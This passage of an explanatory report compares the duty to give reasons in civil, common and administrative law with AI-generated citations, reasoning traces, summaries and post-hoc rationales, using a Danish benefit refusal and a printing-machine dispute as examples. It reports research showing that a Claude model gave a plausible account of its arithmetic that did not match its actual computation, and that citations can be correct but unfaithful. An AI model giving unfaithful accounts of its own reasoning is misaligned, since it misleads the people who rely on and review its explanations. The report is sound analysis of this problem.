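# Legal reason-giving and AI justifications in civil law, common law and administrative law

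## What counts as a justification, in law and in AI research?

Courts and public authorities in most legal systems must give reasons for many of their decisions. A statement of reasons sets out the facts and law on which a decision rests. It lets the losing party see why they lost and decide whether to appeal, and it lets a higher court check the reasoning. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text now produce something that looks similar. They cite sources, write out steps of reasoning and offer explanations when asked. Lawyers and AI researchers both call these texts "explanations", "reasons" or "justifications", but they hold them to different standards.

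In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) list four functions of giving reasons in law: it improves the decision, helps the person affected to contest it, respects both sides as people who act on reasons, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. They also point out that reason-giving is both a process and a product. An official who knows that a written explanation will be due may decide more slowly and carefully, even before starting to write it.

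### Legal explanation and causal explanation

A Danish welfare benefit illustrates the main distinction. Section 87 of the Danish Child's Act (*barnets lov*), reprinted in a Gentofte municipality leaflet for parents, requires municipalities to compensate lost earnings for people who support a child under 18 at home. The child must have a substantial and permanent loss of physical or mental function, or a serious (*indgribende*, closer to "far-reaching") chronic or long-term illness. Care at home must be a necessary consequence of the child's condition. A minister's answer to the Danish parliament also mentions the condition that a parent is the most suitable person to provide the care.

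Suppose that a parent stays at home with a sick child, applies for the compensation and is refused. The municipality accepts that the child is ill but finds that the illness is not "serious". In one such dispute, decision C-25-02, the national appeals board Ankestyrelsen turned down the mother of a premature baby because nobody had found a serious chronic or long-term illness in the child. It did so even though premature babies run a higher risk of grave complications from infections and the board accepted that some months of home care after maternity leave made sense.

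A legal explanation connects a decision to the facts and the law that justify it. For the parent, it would name section 87, describe what the file shows about the illness and state why this falls short of "serious". A causal explanation describes what actually produced the decision. It might mention the caseworker's training, the refusals she had read that week, or her brain activity. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, uses a refused social benefit to argue that administrative law requires only the legal kind. In his description, the usual letter states the rules, reports that the application did not meet the criteria, and tells the applicant how to reapply or complain. Nobody expects it to describe the caseworker's brain activity. Slosser would hold AI-assisted decisions to the same standard, though other scholars dispute that this is enough.

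Legal theory has an older version of the same distinction. *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira, 2014) reviews the debate over "discovery", how a judge actually reaches a decision, and "justification", the public case for it. The philosopher Neil MacCormick held that what prompts a judge to favour one side is separate from whether good reasons support that side. Richard Wasserstrom used the distinction to ease a long dispute between legal formalists and American realists. In his view, the formalists, who saw judgments as deductions from rules, had been studying justification, while the realists, who looked to judges' hunches and policy preferences, had been studying discovery.

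Silveira thinks the two words are too coarse, and divides each into reasons, acts and processes. His most useful category for AI is reasons of discovery, the considerations that moved the judge. These can be a statute, a desirable consequence or a prejudice, and they may or may not reappear as arguments in the judgment. They give a level of explanation between the decision-maker's neurons and the letter announcing the decision. The caseworker may have refused because the symptoms seemed too mild, or because the budget had run out and "not serious" was the easiest legal ground to find. The parent could receive the same letter in both cases. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters. On Silveira's reading, Joseph Raz cared only that the decision is the one the reasons require, even if the decision-maker arrived at it by chance, while Ronald Dworkin thought that in very hard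 cases one must ask whether the decision-maker decided responsibly.

### Civil law, common law and administrative law

Comparative lawyers group national legal systems into traditions. Merryman and Pérez-Perdomo, in *The Civil Law Tradition*, mean by this a shared set of inherited attitudes to law, which is why France and Germany can belong together despite different rules and different courts. The civil law tradition goes back to Roman law and predominates in Europe, all of Latin America and many parts of Asia and Africa. Its central texts are codes, statutes that aim to cover a whole area of law systematically. The judge establishes the facts and applies the code, in the summary given by the Robbins Collection's *The Common Law and Civil Law Traditions*. Merryman and Pérez-Perdomo report the traditional picture of the judge as a civil servant who applies legislation mechanically, but add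 that scholars have contested it and that constitutional review has given judges more weight. (The phrase "civil law" can also mean the law of private disputes, as opposed to criminal law. In comparisons between legal systems it means the tradition.)

The common law tradition is conventionally dated to the Norman conquest of England in 1066. *The Civil Law Tradition* credits the British Empire with spreading it to countries including the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Judges are central to it. Courts built much of the law case by case, and the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. A judge's written reasons therefore both explain the outcome to the parties and supply the rule from which lawyers will argue in later cases. The contrast with civil law is one of degree. Common law jurisdictions also have codes, though these play a smaller role, and courts in both traditions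 now review whether legislation is constitutional.

Administrative law is a field within both traditions, not a third tradition. It governs how ministries, agencies and municipalities decide on matters such as permits, taxes, benefits and immigration, and how people can challenge those decisions. Civil law countries often have separate administrative courts, which Merryman and Pérez-Perdomo trace to a very rigid idea of the separation of powers, while the ordinary courts in common law countries tend to hear disputes in all fields. This pattern is rough. Denmark, for example, has a single court system, supplemented by complaint boards such as Ankestyrelsen. The refusal the parent received is an administrative decision, so the rules on officials' reasons apply, and these can differ from the rules on judgments.

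### The forms an AI justification takes

An AI could have drafted the refusal. A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, calculating each piece from all the text so far. Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine the calculation. The model produces its explanations by the same process as its answers. These explanations take four main forms.

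Cited sources are the form of AI justification most familiar to lawyers. Many systems produce them by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever finds relevant documents and a generator, typically a language model, writes the answer with those documents in its input (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026). *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that write the answer and citations in one pass from systems that add or check the citations after drafting. The draft to the parent might cite section 87, a doctor's letter and decision C-25-02. Under the definitions adopted in *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), the citation of C-25-02 is correct if the decision supports the sentence that cites it, and faithful only if the decision also had a causal influence on that sentence. A model can produce a correct but unfaithful citation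 by writing the sentence from what its parameters retain of the training data and then picking a retrieved decision that happens to support it.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that a model generates before its answer. The trace can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. *Thinking*, a documentation page from Claude developer Anthropic, says the model uses this stage to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. In the parent's case, the trace might go through the conditions in section 87, compare the child's hospital stays with earlier cases, lean towards granting the compensation and then turn to refusal. Although the trace reads like deliberation, it is generated text like the letter itself, and only experiments can show whether the written steps settled the outcome.

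Often the caseworker would never see the trace. Anthropic does not return it in raw form under any setting. Instead, a different model writes a summary, which Anthropic says preserves the key ideas. On the newest Claude models, even this summary is hidden unless the developer turns it on. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise offers developers an optional summary in place of the raw text, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the model's reasoning state with an optional summary. However, *Reasoning Tokens*, the documentation of OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, notes that most models and providers do make the reasoning text available. For the refusal, a displayed summary might read: "Reviewed the statutory conditions and compared the symptoms with earlier cases; the illness falls below the threshold." This summary may omit the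 part of the trace that leaned towards a grant.

A post-hoc rationale is an explanation produced after the answer. Suppose the caseworker reads the draft and asks why the illness is not serious. The model generates a reply from the draft, the file and the question, and might say that the child attends nursery most weeks. This procedure does not ensure that the reply matches the calculation behind the draft. Some older systems separated the explanation from the decision by design. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an additional component that learns from sample explanations to write a text about the main model's decision.

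Suppose also that a colleague had typed "probably a refusal" at the top of the file, and that without this note the model would have drafted a grant. A causal explanation of the draft has to include the note, but the citations, the trace, the summary and the rationale could all omit it and still read well.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

AI researchers distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output, and its plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a reader. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal calculations of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that approximated the total and one that determined the last digit, which combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the method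 taught in schools, carrying the 1. That explanation is highly plausible, but it does not match the calculation the researchers found. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Their account is also incomplete, because their technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

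Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, however carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Readers' judgments measure plausibility instead, and language models are good at producing plausible explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to the way they are trained and calls their explanations of themselves "plausible by default". Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

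Researchers must therefore measure faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable because any explanation simplifies, and they call for a graded measure of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

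"Faithful" has a second sense that is easy to confuse with this one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some researchers call an output faithful when it sticks to its input. A draft that reports the doctor's letter accurately is faithful in that sense, even if the letter played no part in the refusal.

An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being legally sound. "The note at the top of the file tipped the result" would faithfully explain the draft but give the municipality no lawful ground for refusing. A letter that applies section 87 correctly may be a good legal explanation but an unfaithful account of how the model came to write it.

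### Four kinds of legal requirement

Four kinds of legal rules on giving reasons matter for AI, and they differ in what they regulate. This classification is the report's own, and no code or court lists the four together under these names.

| Requirement | What the rule demands | The question in the parent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A statement of reasons must cover certain matters, such as the legal basis, the facts and the parties' main arguments | Does the letter name section 87, describe the illness and answer the parent's main points? |
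| Actual grounds | The stated reasons must be the ones that really led to the decision | Did the mildness of the illness lead to the refusal, or did the colleague's note? |
| Timing | An authority or court may rely only to a limited extent on reasons it first gives after the decision | Can the municipality bring up nursery attendance for the first time on appeal? |
| Authorship | The responsible judge or official must have considered the case and formed the reasons | Did the caseworker study the file, or only sign the draft? |

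A decision can satisfy one requirement and fail another. If the caseworker signs the AI's draft without opening the file, the letter may meet a content requirement while breaching an authorship requirement. If she studies the file, decides that the budget cannot cover another grant and sends the same letter, she has considered the case herself, but the letter conceals her actual reason.

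## What must a court's reasons contain in civil law countries?

French courts before the Revolution did not normally explain their judgments. According to *La non-motivation des décisions judiciaires dans l'ancien droit*, this was a custom, and no statute forbade courts to give reasons. A law of August 1790 ended the custom by requiring courts to state the reasons for their judgments. The duty is now standard well beyond Europe. Lacabarats (2022), in *Motivation des décisions de justice*, finds it in the codes of civil procedure of Québec, Lebanon, Madagascar, Benin and Senegal, among others.

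### The duty in the codes and constitutions

Article 455 of the French Code of Civil Procedure requires a judgment to briefly set out the parties' claims and pleas, state its reasons and give the decision in an operative part, which contains the order (French Business Law, *Article 455 of the French Code of civil procedure*). Under Article 458, a judgment without reasons is void (French Business Law). A plea (*moyen*) is a legal ground for a claim or defence, such as the expiry of a time limit. Courts must answer pleas but need not answer mere arguments. BOFiP (2012), the French tax administration's official guidance, traces this distinction to a 1970 Court of Cassation ruling.

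Section 313(3) of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure (ZPO) requires a short summary of the considerations of fact and law on which the decision rests. Jura Online's *Entscheidungsgründe*, a course on writing judgments, quotes this rule and says that one function of the reasons is to persuade the losing party by dealing with its arguments. Section 286 also requires the judgment to state the grounds that guided the judge's conviction on the facts. The German constitution, the Basic Law, contains no express duty to give reasons, but Article 103(1) guarantees a hearing, and courts take this to mean that judges must consider what the parties submit.

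The sixth paragraph of Article 111 of Italy's constitution requires reasons for all judicial decisions. The seventh guarantees an appeal to the Court of Cassation, on points of law, against judgments and against measures that restrict personal liberty. Without those reasons, the Court of Cassation could hardly check how a lower court applied the law. Parliament can allow shorter reasons, as it has done several times, but it cannot abolish the requirement by ordinary statute.

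These are mainly content requirements, although some of the wording also suggests an actual-grounds requirement. The 1790 law referred to the reasons that "determined" the judgment, and section 286 ZPO refers to the grounds that "guided" the judge. For criminal cases, French Business Law's *Article 485 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure* includes the sentence "The grounds form the basis of the decision." How much this wording requires of a court depends on what a higher court can do about a breach.

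### How higher courts review defective reasons

The French Court of Cassation does not retry cases. Under Article 604 of the code, it reviews only whether the judgment conforms to the law, according to CJFA (2019), teaching material from a Franco-German law centre. A judgment breaches Article 455 if it leaves a plea unanswered or gives contradictory reasons, which the court treats as no reasons at all because they cancel each other out. Insufficient reasons usually come under a separate heading, lack of legal basis (*manque de base légale*). In these cases, the lower court gave reasons but omitted a finding the statute requires, so the Court of Cassation cannot tell whether the lower court applied the statute correctly.

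German law treats missing reasons as an "absolute" ground of appeal, which means the appellant need not show that the defect affected the outcome. The Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, applied this rule in *4 AZR 250/12* (2013). A telecoms worker wanted a declaration that older collective agreements, with a 34-hour week, still governed his job. The first court dismissed his claim as forfeited. The regional labour court disagreed and spent almost five pages explaining why he had not forfeited the claim, but never explained why he had a claim in the first place. The Bundesarbeitsgericht quashed the judgment without examining the merits and sent the case back. In its view, reasons are missing when a reader cannot recognise which findings of fact and legal considerations were decisive. Reasons that are merely incomplete or wrong do not count as missing.

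Less serious defects can still get a judgment set aside in other ways. In OLG München's *Endurteil v. 03.02.2022* (2022), the Munich Higher Regional Court sent a case back because the lower court's statement of facts and its reasons were both inadequate. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), in a judgment available on the legal database Omnilex (2017), quashed a ruling against a car buyer seeking a refund because the appeal court had recorded no facts that the BGH could review. According to BGH's *IX ZR 261/12*, it makes an exception where enough of the facts can be gathered from the reasons to answer the legal question. In a later decision on Omnilex (2022), the BGH found a breach of Article 103(1) because an appeal court had ignored a claimant's decisive submissions and the evidence offered for them. If no appeal is available, the party can ask the same court to reopen the case under section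 321a ZPO, as translated by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection.

Italy has narrowed this kind of review. After a reform in 2012, the joint divisions of the Court of Cassation held in judgment no. 8053 of 2014 that Article 111 still protects a "constitutional minimum" of reasoning. The court quashes a judgment whose reasons are physically absent, merely apparent, irreconcilably contradictory or incomprehensible, but no longer one whose reasons are only insufficient. Reasons are "apparent" if they look like reasons but don't show why the winning party won, for example a formula that would fit any case.

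All of these tests apply to the text of the judgment and the case file. If a judge decided out of irritation with a lawyer, and then wrote a coherent judgment that answered every plea, the judgment would pass. Evidence of bias can support a challenge to the judge, but that is a different remedy with its own rules of proof. The judge therefore has a duty, expressed in the words "determined" and "guided", that review for defective reasons can hardly enforce.

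### The French and German forms

Until 2019, a judgment of the French Court of Cassation was typically a single sentence. Clauses beginning with *attendu que* ("whereas") set out the facts and the rule before the order, often in less than a page. This form presents the outcome as a deduction and leaves out doubts, rejected readings of the statute and practical consequences. CJFA attributes the difficulty of these texts partly to their legal logic and partly to judicial policy and practice. Lower courts wrote in a similar way. A member of the Assemblée nationale passed on the complaint that paragraphs of ten or twelve lines make lay readers suspect the courts of cultivating a social and cultural distance. The ministry cited Article 455 in its answer.

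In October 2019 the Court of Cassation switched to ordinary sentences, numbered paragraphs and headings for the facts, the pleas and the court's answer. In important cases it also gives fuller reasons, which can cite its own earlier decisions and explain its choice of interpretation. According to a contribution published by AHJUCAF, an association of French-speaking supreme courts, the reforms are connected with legitimacy, and the court should persuade and rely on the authority of its arguments. Readers now learn more about why the court prefers one interpretation, but still not whether the judges found the question easy or which consideration changed a judge's mind.

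German judgments have been more discursive for a long time, but they follow a strict order. TU Darmstadt's *Hinweise zur Lektüre von Urteilen* lists the four parts: a heading that names the court and the parties, the operative part, the facts and the grounds. The result comes first and the grounds follow, a technique called *Urteilsstil* (judgment style). Jura Online illustrates it with a dispute over a printing machine:

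1. The machine is defective.
2. A thing is defective if its actual condition falls short of the condition it should have, to the buyer's disadvantage.
3. That is the case here.
4. The machine prints 450 pages a minute, and the contract promised 500.

The last step is subsumption, the application of a legal rule to the facts. German law students also learn the reverse order, *Gutachtenstil* (opinion style), which starts from an open question and works towards a result. Judges may well think in that order and then reverse it in the published judgment. The judgment shows how the result follows from the rule, but it would read the same whether the judge noticed the 450 pages first or last.

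### Secret deliberations and a single voice

When several judges hear a case together, Article 448 of the French Code of Civil Procedure makes their deliberations secret, and section 43 of the German Judiciary Act forbids judges to disclose their deliberations or votes, even after they leave office. The court publishes one judgment in its own name, normally without vote counts or dissenting opinions, though the German Federal Constitutional Court does publish dissents. Secrecy protects judges from pressure over their individual votes and lets them change their minds without embarrassment.

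A German judge who is outvoted on one question must still vote on the next. If two of three judges consider the printing machine defective, the third must accept that when helping to decide how far the price should fall, and then sign the judgment with the others. The two in the majority may also have had different arguments in mind. The published reasons are the court's and may not describe any one judge's thinking, so it is unclear what a faithful account of a panel's reasoning would look like.

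Courts also normally write their reasons after the vote. In Switzerland, Article 239 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows a court to issue the result alone and write out its reasons only if a party asks within ten days. German courts may announce a judgment and complete the written version later. In 1993, however, the Joint Senate of the highest German federal courts held that a judgment counts as having no reasons if the judges have not written, signed and filed the full text within five months of announcing it. The Joint Senate was concerned that memory fades, so a late text may no longer reliably record what the judges agreed. This modest deadline is one of the few rules on judgments that openly protect the link between the reasons and the real decision, although nobody compares the text with the deliberation.

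Judgments can also be drafted before the vote. At the French Court of Cassation, a reporting judge prepares one or more draft judgments, sometimes with opposite outcomes, for the panel to consider as it deliberates.

### The minimum under the European Convention

The national rules share a minimum standard. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and the European Court of Human Rights has derived a right to a reasoned judgment from it. Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, describes the duty to give reasons as formal because a court can fulfil it even if its reasons are incorrect. Judges must answer only the arguments that could affect the outcome. How much they must write depends on the type of decision and the circumstances.

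In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), a landlord sued a tenant, who argued that the claim was brought too late. The Spanish appeal court ruled for the landlord without mentioning the time limit. The Strasbourg court found a violation because nobody could tell whether the judges had rejected the tenant's argument or overlooked it. In *Helle v Finland* (1997), the Strasbourg court accepted that a higher court may simply endorse the reasons of the court below, provided that the higher court has really addressed the essential issues. In *Hirvisaari v Finland* (2001), it again found a violation because the endorsed reasons looked contradictory.

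Jury trials show how little this minimum can require, because many juries give no reasons. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), a Belgian assize court had convicted Richard Taxquet of taking part in the murder of a former government minister. The jury had received 32 questions about the eight defendants and had answered yes to the four that concerned him, without explanation. The Grand Chamber held that the Convention does not oblige jurors to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Safeguards such as directions from the judge, precise questions or an appeal can make this possible. Taxquet's four questions were brief and did not refer to any particular evidence, so he could not tell why the jury had convicted him when he denied everything. The court therefore found a violation.

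### How AI justifications fit these norms

An AI draft can appear to meet most of these requirements. If a model writes that the printing machine is defective, defines a defect, and compares 450 pages with 500, the text has the form that German courts use. Reviewers can check, as they would with any judgment, whether it answers the seller's plea that the claim is out of time and whether its reasons contradict each other. But fluent text can still lack adequate reasons, as the five pages on forfeiture in the German labour case show. If a model wrote at length about the wrong issue, or filled a paragraph with phrases that suit every sales dispute, its reasons would count as missing in Germany and as only apparent in Italy.

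The raw reasoning trace is more like judges' private deliberations. It might contain an initial view that a ten per cent shortfall is trivial, a tentative conclusion that the claim should be dismissed, and then a second look at the contract. No civil code requires judges to include such things in the judgment. It is less clear whether the secrecy of deliberations covers the trace. The secrecy rules protect judges' votes and independence, which a model does not have, though its log could reveal what a judge asked and which way she was leaning. Article 6 also supports disclosure. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that the right to adversarial proceedings obliges judges to disclose relevant documents in the court's hands. A trace could count as such a document or as part of the deliberation. When they wrote, no case law had clarified what either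 right means for judicial AI.

A post-hoc rationale is written after the outcome is reached, as are the reasons in many judgments. But once judges have signed their reasons, those reasons are the official basis of the decision, and the judgment can be overturned if they are defective. A model's later explanation has no such status unless a judge adopts it, which raises legal problems of its own. The displayed summary also differs from the "short summary" in section 313(3) ZPO, because that rule concerns the court's own considerations, while the displayed summary condenses a trace that judges may not have read.

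### Hendrickx's argument and a reply

Hendrickx examines how drafting with generative AI affects judges' duty to state reasons. She thinks judges can save time on summaries and spend it on justification, and can use a chatbot to challenge their arguments. But she concludes that current systems are inappropriate for courts. Her main standard is legitimacy, which she ties to whether the public regards courts as worthy of their role. Training data may misrepresent the law, especially since only about 4% of Dutch and 1% of Belgian judgments are published. Private companies choose the data and build in values that judges cannot see. Judges may also defer to the output, and she argues that they cannot adequately justify relying on it because they cannot see how the system reached it.

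Some of her points, such as ChatGPT's lack of sources after early 2022, describe the chatbots of the time. She also concludes too quickly that language models cannot satisfactorily assist judges because they merely predict words. How a system produces an argument does not determine whether the argument is good. Her point about opacity holds up better. To the common objection that judges are black boxes too, she replies that people who give reasons can regulate themselves by those reasons. A judge who writes that a ten per cent shortfall is a defect has grounds to treat the next machine with that shortfall the same way. In her view, AI cannot regulate itself like this, and its errors can spread faster and more widely without anyone being clearly accountable for them.

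The best reply accepts this and focuses on the judge who signs the judgment. On Hendrickx's own account, the duty is formal and requires the judge to justify the result. She can do that by checking the contract, the page count and the definition of a defect, without knowing how the model came to write the sentence. Once she adopts the reasons, she can hold herself to them as if she had drafted every word. Civil law has never required a record of how the text was written, and it deliberately conceals much of that history when the writers are human.

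This reply works only if the judge has checked the draft. If she signs it unread, the judgment may be identical to one she checked, and a court of cassation looking for defective reasons would find nothing wrong with either. Hendrickx suggests moving towards a "substantive" duty to give reasons, with more robust justification, but concedes that the extra work could cancel out the time saved. More legal reasoning would not show whether the judge had checked the draft, because a model can write that too. A duty to disclose how she used the system might, but the higher court would still have to rely on her own account.

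## What must a judge's reasons contain in common law countries?

England has no equivalent of Article 455 of the French code. Judges there developed the duty to give reasons case by case and fairly late. In 1983 the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, appeared to reject a general duty in *Selvanayagam*. A year later, in *Lai Wee Lian v Singapore Bus*, the Privy Council strongly endorsed the duty but elsewhere in the same opinion approved of *Selvanayagam*.

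### How English courts built the duty

The Court of Appeal stated the general principle in *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* in February 1999. The buyers of a flat in Manchester had sued a valuer for negligence, and the expert witnesses disagreed. The trial judge preferred the valuer's experts and dismissed the claim, but his 29-page judgment did not explain why he preferred them. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, although according to *A Duty to give Reasons?* (2000), a case note in the Cambridge Law Journal, nobody disputed that the evidence allowed his conclusion.

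Hill (2026), in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, reprints Lord Justice Henry's two grounds for the duty to give reasons. The losing party must know why they lost, and having to give reasons "concentrates the mind" of the judge. How much the judge must write depends on the dispute. If the question is which of two witnesses is telling the truth about what they remember, the judge may only need to say whom she believes. If the parties have exchanged analysis, as experts do, she must engage with it and explain why she prefers one side.

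*Flannery* prompted a wave of applications to appeal over inadequate reasons. In 2002 the Court of Appeal heard three such appeals together, in *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick*, to settle how much detail the duty required. Lord Phillips held that a judge need not answer every argument or list every factor that influenced her. She must identify the issues vital to her conclusion and explain how she resolved them. Even if she fails to do so, an appeal succeeds only if the losing party, knowing the evidence and the submissions, still cannot understand the decision. Lord Phillips thought that the European Court of Human Rights did not require judges to explain why they preferred one piece of evidence to another. English law does require this when experts disagree, although the explanation can be as short as saying that one expert was better qualified.

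Lady Justice Falk (2025), in *GLAS SAS (London Branch) v European Topsoho SARL & Ors*, applied these principles to a short oral ruling. Xinbo, a Chinese partnership, had missed the deadline for filing its defence. The deputy judge barred it from defending the claim unless it paid €10 million into court and secured the return of disputed shares. He mentioned the "surreality" of Xinbo's position and said that €10 million struck him as a round figure. Falk held that he had barely engaged with Xinbo's case and had not explained why it should pay more than the €9 million that another judge had required from a related company with a worse procedural record. But the order stood, because the Court of Appeal heard a full day's argument and decided the matter for itself.

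The duty to give reasons still varies between courts and types of decision. Lord Justice Henry made exceptions for magistrates' courts and for many orders on legal costs. Magistrates began to give reasons after the Human Rights Act came into force, and judges must now briefly explain a costs order if the reason for it is not obvious. Some case management decisions still need no reasons, and an English criminal jury announces only "guilty" or "not guilty". New Zealand's Chief Justice said in 2000 that her country's case law did not require courts to give reasons in every case. In the United States, federal judges who try a civil case without a jury must set out their findings of fact and conclusions of law, but the Supreme Court rejects most petitions without explanation.

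### Reasons that bind later courts

Reasons have more legal effect in common law countries because a higher court's reasons can bind lower courts. Only the reasoning necessary to the result, called the *ratio decidendi* or ratio, is binding, not passing remarks, known as *obiter dicta*. Suppose an English appeal court hears the dispute over the printing machine that manages 450 pages a minute instead of the promised 500. If it orders the seller to pay without giving reasons, it settles only that dispute. If it adds "because the machine falls short of a figure in the contract", its reason also covers a machine that prints 499. If it instead writes "because a ten per cent shortfall disrupts commercial printing", the seller of the 499-page machine can still win.

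The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer analysed this effect in "Giving Reasons" (1995). He argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives one provisionally commits to deciding the other cases it covers in the same way. They can depart from that commitment later, but they must then explain why. Hendrickx's point that judges can regulate themselves by their stated reasons rests on the same idea. Schauer's argument also explains why a court might prefer to give no reason, since it cannot foresee every case that the reason will cover.

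Modern judges openly accept that they make law for future cases when they explain their decisions, as the legal scholar Sherwin observes. She also reports Schauer's worry that a judge deciding one concrete dispute is prone to cognitive biases when she makes rules for others. Judges can respond by saying less. In *Dillon v Legg* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a mother who had seen a car kill her daughter to claim for the shock. It listed factors for later courts to weigh, such as how close the claimant was to the accident and to the victim. Justice Burke dissented, partly because he thought this left later courts without a clear limit. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) discusses Burke's criticism alongside Jeremy Waldron's broader view that the rule of law always obliges courts to formulate a general norm.

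Most judgments, such as a county court decision on a flat in Manchester, bind no other court. An Australian judge, Mahoney, called the development of the law "peripheral" to a judgment's purpose. The parties need reasons in every case, while later courts need them mainly from appeal courts.

### Signed opinions and dissents

Common law appeal judges usually sign their opinions. In *GLAS*, Falk wrote the judgment and her two colleagues agreed with it. A judge who supports the result for different reasons can write a concurring opinion, and one who opposes it can dissent. Readers therefore learn far more about divisions within the court than they would from a French or an ordinary German judgment. But separate opinions can make the law harder to find. If three judges hold the printing machine defective for three different reasons, there may be no ratio that a majority supports. Not all common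 law panels give individual opinions. According to LAG, a legal publisher, the essential reasons of an English tribunal panel must be those of the tribunal as a whole.

A dissent puts pressure on the majority to answer the strongest argument against its result. A trial judge sits alone and faces no such pressure, so appeal courts require her to do something similar. In *Simetra v Ikon* (2019), Lord Justice Males held that fairness requires a judge to deal with apparently compelling evidence against her conclusion. Falk advises judges to concentrate on why the losing side's case fails. Accepting the winner's arguments "for the reasons they give" will usually not be enough.

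### Must judges report what moved them?

English courts often seem to require judges to state their actual grounds. Lord Phillips asked for the matters that a judge found "critical to his decision". In guidance that Hill reprints, Falk says that a judge approving a transcript of her ruling can add reasoning she had in mind but left out by mistake, but not justifications made up afterwards. In a 2026 case about North Tyneside magistrates, a deputy High Court judge refused to let the magistrates supply new reasons, because decision-makers explaining themselves late may defend the original decision "consciously or unconsciously".

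When a judge's stated reasons are unclear, however, an appeal court searches the evidence and submissions for reasons that "cogently justify" the decision. Appeal courts do not examine the judge's mind, so the reasons they find may be ones the judge never thought of. *Explainable AI and Law* (Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues, 2023) examined the rules in Germany, France, Denmark and the United Kingdom, as well as EU and European human rights law. These differed slightly, but none required a full causal explanation.

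Scholars disagree about how honest judges ought to be. David Shapiro's "In Defense of Judicial Candor" (1987), which Lord Phillips cited in *English*, argues that reasons restrain judges' power only if judges mean what they write. A judge who hides her real reason behind a more acceptable one shields it from criticism and appeal. Scott Idleman, in "A Prudential Theory of Judicial Candor" (1995), treats candour as one value that a judge may have to weigh against others, such as public confidence in the courts. Compromise opinions give his view some support, since a judge who writes for a majority of five may have to drop the argument she finds strongest to keep the fifth vote.

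Neither of them wants judges to report on their own psychology. In "Beyond Candor" (1990), Scott Altman even doubts that judges should examine their own motives too closely, because a judge who believes the law constrains her may follow it more faithfully.

Shapiro has the better argument where precedent is involved. If the appeal court ruled against the seller because he had been evasive in the witness box, but wrote that any shortfall from a contractual figure is a defect, honest sellers would lose later cases under a rule that the judges never believed in. To avoid this, judges need only believe that their stated reasons justify the result. Those reasons need not be what caused the decision, since a judge can sincerely believe in a reason that made no difference to her vote. Nor is it enough for a judge to report honestly what caused the decision. The remark in *GLAS* about a round figure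 was probably a truthful account of how the deputy judge chose €10 million, but it did not justify the amount.

### How an AI draft can state the wrong ratio

A language model can easily produce a judgment that answers every argument the seller made. Males held that a judge must say enough "to show that care has been taken", but detail is weak evidence of care when a model can supply it. Lord Justice Henry's point that giving reasons concentrates the mind also depends on the judge doing the thinking. This raises the separate question of whether a judge can adopt reasons she did not write.

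The particular danger for precedent is that the draft generalises too far. Suppose an appeal judge decides for the buyer because a ten per cent shortfall is serious in commercial printing, and asks a model to write up her reasons. The draft contains the sentence "Goods are defective whenever they fail to meet a figure stated in the contract." It reaches the outcome she wanted and deals with all the seller's points. The parties have little reason to object, because the buyer wins under either version. Once the court issues the judgment, however, a trial judge may feel bound to rule against the seller of the 499-page machine. A later court could treat the sentence as wider than the facts required, but only after someone has paid to litigate the point. To catch the problem before the judgment is issued, the judge would have to consider what other cases each sentence would decide.

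The other forms of AI justification would not help much. Models sometimes invent precedents, and a draft that cites a real one might still state its ratio too broadly. The reasoning trace might contain the narrower wording, but later courts will read the published judgment, not the trace. If the seller complains that the judgment doesn't explain why the court preferred the buyer's expert, the judge could ask the model for a post-hoc rationale. Under Falk's guidance, she could add that explanation only if it was in her own mind when she gave judgment, and the model's text is not evidence that it was.

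*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) reports that common law judges use AI in bail and sentencing decisions but resist it in the core work of adjudication, because they think it threatens their control over precedent. They have good reason to be cautious, since a judgment can create a ratio that the judge did not intend.

### Tests on precedent and on advocacy

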